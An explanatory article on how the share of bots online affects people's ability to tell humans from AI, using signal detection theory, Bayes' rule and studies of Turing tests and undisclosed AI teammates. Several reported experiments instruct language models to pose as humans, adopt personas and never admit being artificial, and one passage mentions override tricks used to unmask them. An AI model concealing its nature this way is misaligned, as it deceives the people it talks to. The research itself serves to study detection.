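# How the share of bots online affects people's ability to judge who is human

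## Why does the share of bots matter when judging one stranger?

A bot is an account or conversation partner whose messages come from software. Bots have been online for decades, and for much of that time a few stilted sentences gave them away. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text on almost any subject, and anyone with a little technical skill can connect one to an account. So people who talk to strangers online have to judge, often without noticing, whether each one is human. That judgment rests partly on what the stranger writes and partly on how common bots are in that place, which people tend to think about much less.

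Suppose someone asks a home-repair forum about a leaking dishwasher, and within a minute an account they have never seen before replies. The advice is sound, but the reply thanks the poster for a great question and lays out the steps a bit too neatly. It sounds slightly like a bot, but a polite retired appliance engineer could also have written it. The poster should be fairly sure it came from a bot if nine in ten new accounts on the site are bots, but not at all sure if the same reply appears on a small forum where members vouch for newcomers.

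### What counts as a bot

Researchers define "bot" in several ways. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) defines bots as social media accounts that are fully or partly automated, because automation, unlike the owner's intent, is an objective criterion. This definition includes accounts that follow a brand en masse to make it look popular, as well as harmless ones that collect news for their followers.

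For someone judging a stranger, other differences matter more. A scripted account posts from templates or repeats other people's posts, and it usually can't give a sensible answer to an off-topic question. An account that runs on a language model can answer both that question and a follow-up. A person who pastes a chatbot's text into the reply box counts as human here because they read the question and decided to post, though the classification is less clear if they approve messages without reading them. Such people are also regularly mistaken for bots because their text looks like a bot's.

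People and companies also run some assistants openly, under a label, so nobody has to guess what they are. X, formerly Twitter, now has both declared and suspected bots. The company has launched bot accounts for its own chatbot, Grok. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the platform asks accounts that behave like bots to prove that a human runs them, using a selfie video or a phone's face or fingerprint reader. The check establishes that a person is holding the phone, but that person can still paste in AI text afterwards. From here on, "bot" means an undisclosed one, usually a language model, unless the text says otherwise.

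The share of bots, which statisticians call a base rate, is the actual proportion of participants in a given place who are bots. The believed share, or prior, is the proportion a person assumes before seeing any evidence about a particular partner. The two can differ widely, partly because the true share is hard to measure on a real platform.

Even in an experiment, the share of bots depends on which accounts are counted. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed five days of activity on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bot accounts, so 26% of the accounts were bots. But only 86 of the humans actively took part, and the four campaigns behind the bots each started with five of their twenty accounts switched on. Among active participants, the share was therefore about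 19% at the start, and it would have been 48% with every bot in use. The share that matters to a user is the one among accounts that might plausibly reply to them.

### Hits, false alarms and the two measures of a judge

Take "bot" as the signal, the thing the judge is trying to detect. A hit is a bot that the judge correctly calls a bot. A false alarm is a human whom the judge wrongly calls a bot. The hit rate is the fraction of all bots that the judge catches, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of all humans that the judge flags. Since one rate concerns only bots and the other only humans, neither depends arithmetically on how many bots there are. (Judges may behave differently when bots become rare, which is a psychological matter and not an arithmetical one.)

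A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because someone who calls everybody a bot catches every bot. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants took advice on a donation from either a language model or another person. Everyone advised by a language model correctly believed it was one, but only 64% of those advised by a human believed they had chatted with a human. If the other 36% thought they had chatted with a machine, the participants had a perfect hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 36%.

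Psychologists use signal detection theory to turn the two rates into two other numbers, which separate a judge's skill from a judge's leaning. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the judge separates bots from humans, whatever the leaning. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the judge demands before saying "bot". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the question of when language models should act, gives the standard formulas:

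d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve below which that percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The formulas use a single scale of how much someone seems like a machine. Humans form one bell curve along it, and bots form another further up. Both curves are assumed to have the same spread, though real data can violate this. The distance between the two peaks is d′, so a d′ of 0 means that the curves coincide and the judge is guessing. The judge draws a line on the scale and says "bot" to everything above it. The criterion, c, is the position of that line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the line is above the midpoint, so more doubtful cases pass as human.

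A judge who catches 73% of bots and wrongly flags 28% of humans has z values of 0.61 and −0.58, which give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of almost exactly 0. The judge has moderate skill and no leaning toward either answer. If the same judge became warier of accusing people and raised c to 0.6, the hit rate would drop to 50% and the false-alarm rate to about 12%. d′ would still be 1.2, because the judge would be no better at telling bots from humans.

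People differ from this imaginary judge in both respects. Kenny et al. (2022), in *Duped by Bots*, asked participants whether each of 50 Twitter profiles belonged to a human or a bot, and found modest sensitivity and a criterion that favoured "human". Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed undisclosed AI teammates in small groups that worked by text chat, and afterwards asked 786 people which teammates were human and which were AI. The hit rate was 31.7% and the false-alarm rate was 27.6%, which gives a d′ of 0.117, too close to 0 to distinguish from guessing.

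The same rates give a c of about 0.54, a clear lean towards "human". Some of that lean arises because people answered "not sure" about one time in six, and those answers count as not saying "bot". Excluding them lowers c to about 0.38 and hardly changes d′.

### What a verdict is worth

The person with the dishwasher does not need to know what fraction of bots they would catch. They need the reverse: given that this reply strikes them as a bot's, how likely is it to be one? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, answers that. It is simplest in odds. If 20% of accounts are bots, the odds that a random account is a bot are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is then a multiplication:

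odds of a bot after the verdict = odds of a bot before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a verdict occurs with bots than with humans. For a "bot" verdict, it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the judge above, that is 0.73 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.6. Where bots are 20% of accounts, a "bot" verdict raises the odds that the account is a bot from 0.25 to about 0.65, a probability of 39%. The verdict is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, even though the judge does better than chance.

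For a "human" verdict, the ratio is the fraction of bots judged human divided by the fraction of humans judged human, which is 0.27 ÷ 0.72, or 0.375. Multiplying the prior odds of a bot, 0.25, by this ratio gives about 0.09, so there is a 91% chance that the stranger is human.

Here is the same judge in four places:

| Share of bots | "Bot" verdicts that are right | "Human" verdicts that are right | All verdicts that are right |
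|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 98% | 72% |
| 20% | 39% | 91% | 72% |
| 50% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| 90% | 96% | 23% | 73% |

The top row is easier to understand as counts. Among 10,000 accounts with 5% bots, there are 500 bots and 9,500 humans. The judge catches 365 of the bots but also flags 28% of the humans, or 2,660 people. About seven in eight of the 3,025 flagged accounts are therefore human. This happens because humans far outnumber bots, not because the judge got worse at reading replies.

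When 90% of the accounts are bots, the same judge misses 2,430 of the 9,000 bots and correctly accepts 720 of the 1,000 humans. More than three quarters of the 3,150 accounts that pass as human are therefore bots. The judge's accusations are nearly always correct, but there is good reason to doubt the judge's conclusion that an account is human. Where bots are rare, the same level of skill produces mostly false accusations.

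This judge's "bot" verdicts are more likely wrong than right when bots make up less than about 28% of participants, and the judge's "human" verdicts are more likely wrong than right when bots make up more than about 73%. A judge who knew the share could adjust the criterion to suit it, but changing the criterion doesn't increase sensitivity.

Where bots are rare, catching more of them hardly makes a "bot" verdict more reliable. The judges in the donation experiment caught 100% of bots but also flagged 36% of humans. If 5% of accounts were bots, their "bot" verdicts would be right 13% of the time, compared with 12% for the judge in the table. Reducing false alarms would help a great deal. If the table's judge still caught 73% of bots but flagged only 3% of humans, a "bot" verdict would be right 56% of the time at the same 5% share. That would require a d′ of about 2.5, twice what this judge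 has.

This judge is better than many real ones. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) applies signal detection to Turing tests (tests of whether a judge can tell a machine's answers from a person's). It reports that human judges facing the language model GPT-5 had a d′ of 0.77 on one kind of task and 0.27 on another. A judge with a d′ of 0.27 and no bias toward either answer would catch about 55% of bots and flag about 45% of humans. Where a fifth of accounts are bots, that judge's "bot" verdict raises the probability that an account is a bot from 20% to 24%. With the rates that Yan and colleagues measured, it rises to 22%. When a judge's impression is such weak evidence, nearly everything the judge can know about whether a stranger is a bot comes from the share of bots.

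The share of bots matters less when the evidence is strong. A verdict of "bot" or "human" doesn't show how strong the judge's evidence was, and some evidence is far stronger than a reply that sounds a bit off. Suppose bots post their own operating instructions a thousand times as often as humans do. If an account does this, the odds that it is a bot are better than 50 to 1, even if the share of bots is only 5%. The share matters most for ordinary, ambiguous messages. Most messages are like this, and a language model with sensible instructions will send few of any other kind.

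### Why a single accuracy figure hides this

The last column of the table shows that the judge is right about 72% or 73% of the time in all four places. A headline such as "people spot bots with 72% accuracy" would be true of every one of them, but it wouldn't help a user decide whether to believe an accusation. Accuracy barely changes because this judge happens to be about equally good with bots (73% caught) and humans (72% accepted), so the mixture makes little difference. When a judge is much better with one group than the other, accuracy changes with the mixture even if the judge's skill stays the same. For example, someone who calls everybody human catches no bots but is 95% accurate where bots are 5% of participants, which is far more accurate than the judge in the table.

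The confusion gets worse when people use "accuracy" for different quantities. Surfshark, a company that sells online privacy software, ran a bot-spotting game with 710 players and reported that they caught 58% of the bots on average, with an average "accuracy" of 66%. The company used "accuracy" to mean how often a player was right when calling a comment a bot's, which statisticians call precision. This is the quantity in the second column of the table, so it depends heavily on the share of bots in the game.

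If we treat the two averages as describing one player, and half the comments came from bots, then the false-alarm rate must have been around 30% and d′ about 0.7. If only a fifth came from bots, the same averages would imply a false-alarm rate of 7% or 8% and a d′ above 1.6. The published averages therefore fit both a mediocre player and a rather good one.

The same caution applies to La Gatta and colleagues' observation that people's precision at spotting bots was typically below one half in earlier studies. This could mean that people are very bad at the task, or that bots were a minority. If 26% of accounts were bots, as in their own data, the judge in the table would have a precision of 48%. If every bot were active and only active humans were counted, the same judge's precision would be 71%. Readers can work out everything else if a study reports hits and false alarms separately along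 with the share of bots, but not if it reports only precision.

### Base-rate neglect

All this would be a technicality if people allowed for the share by instinct. A long line of experiments suggests that they often don't.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told participants that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 professionals. One group heard that 30 were engineers and 70 were lawyers, and the other heard the reverse. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated, for each, the probability that the man was an engineer. The estimates averaged 50% in the group told there were 30 engineers and 55% in the group told there were 70. By Bayes' rule, the gap should have been much larger. Raising the number of engineers from 30 to 70 multiplies the odds that a man is an engineer by about 5.4, so a description that justifies an estimate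 of 50% in the first group justifies about 84% in the second.

Participants understood the proportions and correctly answered 30% or 70%, depending on their group, when asked about a man they knew nothing about. But one of the five descriptions was of Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and no children, whose colleagues liked him. The researchers had written this description to give no hint of his profession. The median answer for Dick was still 50% in both groups, because the uninformative description led participants to ignore the base rate.

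In the chat experiment by Yan and colleagues, people who took a teammate for an AI tended to mention quick replies or a scripted manner, but these impressions had little to do with who was actually an AI. Like Dick's description, a fast, tidy answer about a dishwasher may feel like information about this particular stranger, so that the poster stops asking how many strangers here are bots.

Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, studied a puzzle with almost the same structure as the forum case. In a certain city, 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says it was Green. Respondents were asked how likely it was that the cab was Green. The prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, which gives odds of 12 to 17 and a probability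 of 41%. The median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's reliability, and only about a tenth of respondents gave an answer near 41%. The Green cabs correspond to the bots in the table, and the witness's report corresponds to a reader's impression.

She argued that people ignore base rates because they consider them irrelevant. In one earlier experiment that she cites, participants could choose a written argument that both the cab numbers and the witness mattered, but half chose the argument that only the witness did. She also found that people make more use of a base rate when they can see it as a cause of the outcome. If that carries over to bots, "a fifth of the accounts here are automated" may influence a reader's judgement less than "this site lets a program open a thousand accounts an hour", although only the first gives a base rate the reader could use in Bayes' rule.

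It is uncertain how far the old results apply to real platforms. Kahneman and Tversky's participants were given the proportions and neglected them. Nobody tells users of a real platform what share of accounts are bots, so they can also go wrong by assuming the wrong share. Someone who has the skill of the judge in the table and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but assumes that half of all accounts are bots, will feel 72% sure of each accusation. If the true share is 5%, they will be right 12% of the time. More practice with Bayes' rule would not correct this error.

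## How well can people tell a bot from a human?

The imaginary judge in our example has a d′ of about 1.2. Ordinary people do much worse in short text chats with language models told to act human, and sometimes do worse than guessing. They do better when they can hear or see the other party. A few people who work with AI writing every day are extremely good at recognizing it in full-length articles, but nobody has yet shown the same skill in live chat.

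### Picking the human out of two

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and has to say which is the human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes to send messages of at most 300 characters. The median game had eight messages. Interrogators then named the human and explained their choice, but didn't learn after each round whether they had been right.

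The result depended heavily on how the researchers instructed the model. In one version, they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it little else beyond some background such as recent news. Interrogators picked it over the real human in 36% of games. When the researchers also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, that rose to 73%. The same persona raised the rate for Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B from 38% to 56%.

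The researchers also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that people were trying. If interrogators had clicked at random, they would have picked ELIZA as the human about half the time, but they did so in only 23% of games. Some of those who chose it said an AI wouldn't be so sarcastic or rude.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online participants in 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they gave the persona to GPT-5 instead. Conversations were nearly three times as long, with a median of 22 messages. Interrogators still picked GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56% of the time, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time may have helped people rule out ELIZA, but they still couldn't reliably tell either language model from the human.

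Interrogators must have noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and people but misread it, because if the chats had contained no difference, GPT-4.5 would have won about 50% of the time rather than 73%. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and AIs talk, and that a model with a good persona can fit their idea of a human better than the average participant does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also been told to play a slang-using 19-year-old.

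Undergraduates did somewhat better than the online participants. Against LLaMa with the persona, undergraduates identified the human 55% of the time, compared with 35% for the online participants. They may have benefited from sharing a campus with the human witness, since they could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student in 69% of games.

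### Bots among teammates

An interrogator in a Turing test knows that a machine is present and can spend the whole conversation trying to identify it. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, participants expected their teammates to be other participants and did not know that some could be AI. Groups of three chatted for ten minutes while they ranked items for surviving in winter, discussed a dilemma about a self-driving car or invented a film plot. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents.

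The researchers instructed the agents to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being artificial. Some agents were supportive and others kept disagreeing. The software checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and posted only about half the time, so that replies wouldn't be suspiciously quick.

After the discussion, participants gave 1,572 verdicts on their teammates. Of the 685 verdicts on AI teammates, 358 were "human", 217 (31.7%) were "AI" and the rest were "not sure". Participants also answered "AI" in 27.6% of verdicts on human teammates. Their pooled d′, a measure of how well they told AI from human teammates, was 0.117, where zero is chance. It did not vary reliably by task. In groups with exactly one AI, d′ was even closer to zero, at 0.02 when the agent was contrarian and −0.07 when it was supportive.

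Participants could tell the supportive agents from the contrarian ones, and they rated AI teammates slightly less human than human ones, at 5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale. The difference they perceived was too small to help them much in judging who was human. They also had to judge from memory, because they learned only afterwards that a teammate might have been a machine, when it was too late to ask a trick question.

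### Missing information and unused information

People can fail to recognise a bot for two reasons. Its messages may be so similar to human ones that nobody could tell them apart, or they may differ in ways that the judge overlooks. *Beyond pass or fail* calls the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. Encoding is the information the text contains about its source, and readout is the judge's extraction of that information. A more skilful judge can correct only a failure of readout, because nobody can extract information that the text doesn't contain.

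The conversations in the teamwork experiment contained enough information to usually tell the AI from the humans. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical classifier on features of the conversations, such as word choice and reply times. It picked the AI out of a group of two humans and one agent 95% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and did just as well without the reply times. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bot as more bot-like than a randomly chosen human, was 0.983. If the scores form bell curves, that corresponds to a d′ of about 3, while the participants had a d′ of about 0.1.

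This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the classifier had learned from labelled conversations with the same kind of agent under the same instructions, while the participants had no labels or practice. The classifier's success proves that the conversations contained usable differences, but a person meeting such an agent for the first time would still have to work out which differences mattered.

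*Beyond pass or fail* tested encoding and readout separately, with written answers instead of chat. The researchers collected answers from people and models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. They kept only correct answers, so that nobody could spot the machine by its failure to understand the story. Then 3,824 people each read one story and two answers, one by a human and one by a GPT model. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's.

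To measure encoding, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 12 features of the answers, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. It identified the source with 98% accuracy when the AI answers came from GPT-4 and 92.5% when they came from GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were therefore closer to human ones, but the statistical model could still easily tell them apart.

People's performance fell much further. When they had to find the AI, their d′ dropped from 1.36 with GPT-4's answers to 0.77 with GPT-5's. When they had to find the human, it dropped from 1.10 to 0.27. GPT-5, judging the answers that GPT-5 had written, scored 2.09 at finding the AI and 2.01 at finding the human. This suggests that the drop came mainly from readout, since the differences in the text were still large enough for another judge to use.

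People had trouble partly because they relied on an outdated cue, the length of an answer. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, so those who treated length as a sign of AI were usually right. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. People still gave weight to length, perhaps because of their experience with earlier chatbots, and made little use of the punctuation.

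The GPT models in this experiment had no instructions to sound human. A bot operator who writes a careful persona could remove some of the remaining differences, so the 92.5% figure is probably too high for a well-disguised bot.

### Putting the results on one scale

The d′ values from *Beyond pass or fail* need to be divided by √2 (about 1.41) before they are compared with the one from Yan and colleagues' teamwork experiment. Choosing between two candidates is easier than judging one alone, because the judge has evidence from both. In the standard theory, this makes the result of the formula z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) √2 times as large. *Beyond pass or fail* used the formula without correcting for this, while participants in the teamwork experiment judged each teammate separately.

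Jones and Bergen report how often interrogators chose correctly. For a choice between two, this converts to d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct). On a common scale, which estimates how well the same people would do with one stranger at a time, the results are roughly these:

| What people judged | Source | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, five-minute chat | Jones and Bergen | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona, five-minute chat | Jones and Bergen | 0.5 |
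| GPT-4.5 with a persona, five-minute chat | Jones and Bergen | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 with a persona, 15-minute chat | Jones and Bergen | −0.3 |
| Undisclosed AI teammates, ten-minute group chat | Yan and colleagues | 0.1 |
| GPT-4's written answers | *Beyond pass or fail* | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| GPT-5's written answers | *Beyond pass or fail* | 0.2 to 0.5 |

A negative d′ means that people more often took the bot for the human than the reverse.

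GPT-5's score as a judge falls to between 1.4 and 1.5 after the same correction, but that is probably an underestimate. The researchers calculated d′ for each pair of answers from only eight judgments per task. Their adjustment for such small numbers stops any pair from scoring above about 2.6 before division, a limit not far above GPT-5's average of 2.

### Cues that mislead

People in the teamwork experiment who called a teammate an AI often mentioned quick replies, a scripted manner, repetition or disagreement. The researchers compared these impressions with what the agents had done. Agents used fewer function words (such as "the", "of" and "but"), a wider vocabulary and a more positive tone than humans. They also used more chatty, informal wording, probably because their instructions called for it. Participants tended to take chatty wording as a sign of a human, so they misread one of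 the strongest cues available. They also tended to judge teammates who replied quickly to be AI, although in groups with one AI, reply speed didn't reliably distinguish it from the humans.

People made this kind of mistake before the current models existed. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes research by Jakesch and colleagues in which people assumed that a text with personal pronouns had a human author. But a language model can write "I" and "my" as easily as any other word.

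Jones and Bergen looked at what interrogators asked as well as the reasons they gave. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, which Turing had expected to be central. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Language models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, and can produce similar ones on request.

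Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions. Few of them did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Verdicts were also more accurate when interrogators relied on how a witness handled questions, or on the witness not knowing something an AI would know. Ignorance was therefore better evidence of a human than of a bot, contrary to what some people expect.

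Obvious cues still help people spot poorly disguised bots. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people into three-minute chats in rooms of four, with agents running on small, freely downloadable language models. The humans wrote about five words per message, while the agents wrote more than three times as many and made about half as many spelling mistakes. Participants didn't know how many of the others were AI, but they picked out the humans with 72% overall accuracy.

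Participants correctly identified 66% of the humans, and half of those they marked as human were human. If these averages and the 72% accuracy all describe the same set of verdicts, only about 28% of the people and agents they judged were human, so someone who called everyone an AI would also have been right 72% of the time. But the participants did have some skill. The same figures imply that they caught about 75% of the agents and mistook 34% of the humans for AIs, for a d′ of about 1.1.

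### Text, voice and video

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI content from human content. Most results were close to 50% accuracy. Average accuracy ranged from 28%, among 20 language instructors who judged translations, to 100%, among two poetry experts, but both of these groups were small.

Ramos had 34 estimates because some studies reported more than one result. Accuracy was clearly above one half in only 2 of the 24 estimates for text, compared with 3 of the 7 for images and all 3 for voice. One of those two text estimates came from a study of 21 women, who did far better in a chat when they knew in advance that their partner might be an AI.

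These counts understate how often people have some skill, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges rather than the number of judgments. This makes the margins very wide for small panels. In one study, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet their result doesn't count as clearly above chance. The review is therefore good evidence that most people do poorly with most text, but it cannot rule out that particular people are skilled.

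The three voice studies used recordings, and the largest, with 294 listeners, concluded that people are poorly equipped to recognise cloned voices. Conversation seems to give listeners more clues. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that take spoken input and reply in speech. They recorded 28 volunteers talking with the systems, generally for 20 to 60 seconds, and mixed these recordings with conversations between two people. In an online game, 397 players judged whether the second speaker was a human or a machine.

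The players took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time. They accepted real humans as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. These rates imply a d′ of about 1 to 2.6, depending on the system and language, which is well above the results for most text chats. The researchers had even made the task harder by equalizing pauses and volume and dropping recordings in which a system admitted what it was.

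The systems' main problem was how they spoke. Their logic and memory were close to human in these short conversations, but their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. None of these faults would show in a text chat. However, the data end in September 2025, and developers have good commercial reasons to fix these faults.

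Bots seem easier still to spot on live video. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on video calls with AI agents that had a synthetic face and voice, without telling them beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. Afterwards 80.5% said they had realised this within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had. Participants mentioned unnatural movement, an odd tone of voice and strange facial expressions. The agents also took almost four seconds on average to answer, whereas people talking face to face usually take about a quarter of a second.

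The figure of 80.5% probably overstates how well participants could spot the AI. The researchers asked how long it had taken to realise that the partner was an AI, which told participants the answer, and few people like to admit they were fooled. Everyone in the experiment also talked to an AI, so it couldn't measure how often people mistake a human for one. Someone who suspects every stranger on a video call would have given the same reply. Still, it is hard to imagine four-fifths of the people in a text chat claiming to have known within ten seconds.

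### Do some people do better?

The best evidence of expertise comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They asked freelancers to read nonfiction articles of up to 1,000 words, half from American publications and half written by a language model given the same headlines. Four readers who didn't use language models for writing correctly identified 57% of the AI articles but mistook 52% of the human ones for AI. That is a d′ of about 0.1, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

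One reader in the first group, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background and gave the five experts no training or feedback. On the same articles, the five caught 93% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones, a d′ above 3. They judged 300 articles in all, half written by humans and half by several AI models. The researchers had some of the AI articles paraphrased or written in a more human style to make detection harder, but the experts' majority vote was wrong only once across the 300.

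Individual experts were less dependable than the vote. One caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none after the researchers instructed the model to write more like a human, because this expert treated informality as a sign of a human writer. Another did well with OpenAI's models but flagged 30% of the human articles as AI-written in the batch that included Anthropic's Claude, which this expert had never used.

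Non-experts suspected a model whenever they saw a fancy word or a neutral tone, while experts knew which words models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and recognised their vague, optimistic endings. Experts also noticed that human journalists repeatedly write "says", while models tend to write "notes" or "explains". Non-experts took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, but experts knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

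Some other studies suggest that experience helps. In *Beyond pass or fail*, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at picking GPT-5's answer, and they relied on punctuation and typing errors instead of length. They were no better at picking the human's answer. In the speech game, the players most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that people as a whole could not separate human from AI news text, but those who said they knew more about fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, as people tired and began to call more items fake.

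Deliberate training has a mixed record. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training raised accuracy on text by GPT-3, a model from 2020, to only about 55%. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) cites recent work in which people became accurate after some training, which may have been informal. The two conclusions are compatible because training can range from reading a page of tips to editing AI drafts for months.

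The results from live conversation are less encouraging. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and either knowledge of language models or frequent chatbot use, in the five-minute games or the longer ones. Yan and colleagues found no link between people's sensitivity (d′), their ability to tell bots from humans, and their AI literacy, personality, education or age. Individual participants' scores were also clustered closely around zero, the level expected from guessing, so Yan and colleagues concluded that no small group was good at the task.

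That last conclusion is stronger than the data support. Each participant gave only two verdicts, too few to tell an excellent judge from a lucky one. The pooled results do set a rough limit on the number of excellent judges, which rules out a large group but not a small one. The hit rate exceeded the false alarm rate by about four percentage points, so if everyone else was guessing, about one person in 25 could have been a perfect judge. At the upper end of the margin of error, it could have been one in eleven.

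I expect much of the disagreement comes from what "experience" means and how much text there is to read, but no study has separated the two. Russell and colleagues' experts edited or produced AI prose for a living, while a survey question about chatbot use doesn't distinguish them from casual users. The experts also had a whole article to search for suspicious phrases, whereas an interrogator in a five-minute game had a few short messages from a model instructed to use slang. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts for future tests and letting people practise with feedback, which would show whether the skill carries over to chat.

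### What a forced choice cannot show

In a forced-choice test, a judge has to pick the bot from two candidates. Jones and Bergen's games and *Beyond pass or fail* both used this design, in which the share of bots is fixed at one in two and the judge is told so. Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the interrogators knew from the start that they were talking to one person and one machine.

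Jones and Bergen count this as an advantage, because a judge who meets one witness at a time might assume that nearly all of them are human, or nearly all machines. The design removes that problem completely. Call the two candidates A and B, and suppose that a judge believes a proportion p of all accounts are bots. Let L(A) and L(B) be the likelihood ratios for what each of them wrote. Since exactly one of the two is a bot, Bayes' rule gives:

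odds that A is the bot = [p × (1 − p) × L(A)] ÷ [(1 − p) × p × L(B)] = L(A) ÷ L(B)

The believed share of bots cancels out when people choose between two candidates, so someone who thinks 5% of accounts are bots should pick the same candidate as someone who thinks 90% are, provided they read the messages the same way. General suspicion has no effect either, because it counts equally against both candidates. *Beyond pass or fail* reports a criterion that measures a leaning towards the first or second answer, rather than towards "bot" or "human".

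Jones told the university that people who meet strangers on the internet should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. The experiment does show that a friendly, natural chat is poor evidence of a human. But how confident a person should be also depends on what share of the strangers in that place are bots. The 73% doesn't measure that share, because it comes from a test with one bot in every pair.

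Yan and colleagues' participants judged each teammate separately, so their beliefs about the share of bots could affect their answers. But none had been told that bots might be present, and the researchers did not vary what they believed. To measure the effect of these beliefs, a study would need to show judges one stranger at a time and lead different groups to expect different shares of bots.

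## How does detection change when bots are rare or common?

People judging strangers one at a time must decide how bot-like a message has to be before they call its sender a bot. The best threshold depends on the share of bots and can be calculated exactly using signal detection theory. As fakes become rarer, people who are told after each judgment whether they were right move towards the best threshold, though not always far enough. Without this feedback, people often don't adjust at all, and in some experiments they adjust in the wrong direction.

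### Where an ideal judge draws the line

On the scale introduced earlier, measure positions from the midpoint between the humans' peak and the bots' peak, and call a particular stranger's position x. At the midpoint the two bell curves are equally high, so the evidence favours neither answer. At any other position, the height of the bots' curve divided by the height of the humans' curve is e raised to the power d′ × x. That is the likelihood ratio, so if a share p of participants are bots, Bayes' rule gives:

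odds of a bot = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × e^(d′x)

A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should say "bot" whenever these odds are above 1. Setting them equal to 1 and solving for x gives the best criterion, written c*:

c* = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

If half the participants are bots, the logarithm is 0 and the line should be at the midpoint. The line moves up as bots become rarer and down as they become more common. It moves further for a poor judge than for a good one because the formula divides by d′.

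The following table shows the best a judge can do with a d′ of 1.29, the average people reached with fake videos in an experiment described below.

| Share of bots | Best criterion | Bots caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Verdicts that are right | Right if always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.28 | 5% | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95% |
| 20% | 1.07 | 33% | 4% | 83% | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 74% | 26% | 74% | 50% |
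| 80% | −1.07 | 96% | 67% | 83% | 80% |

When a fifth of participants are bots, the most accurate judge mistakes two thirds of the bots for humans. Catching more bots would mean mislabeling too many humans as bots, because humans outnumber bots four to one. This judge is right only three percentage points more often than someone who calls everyone human. When only 5% of participants are bots, that advantage nearly disappears.

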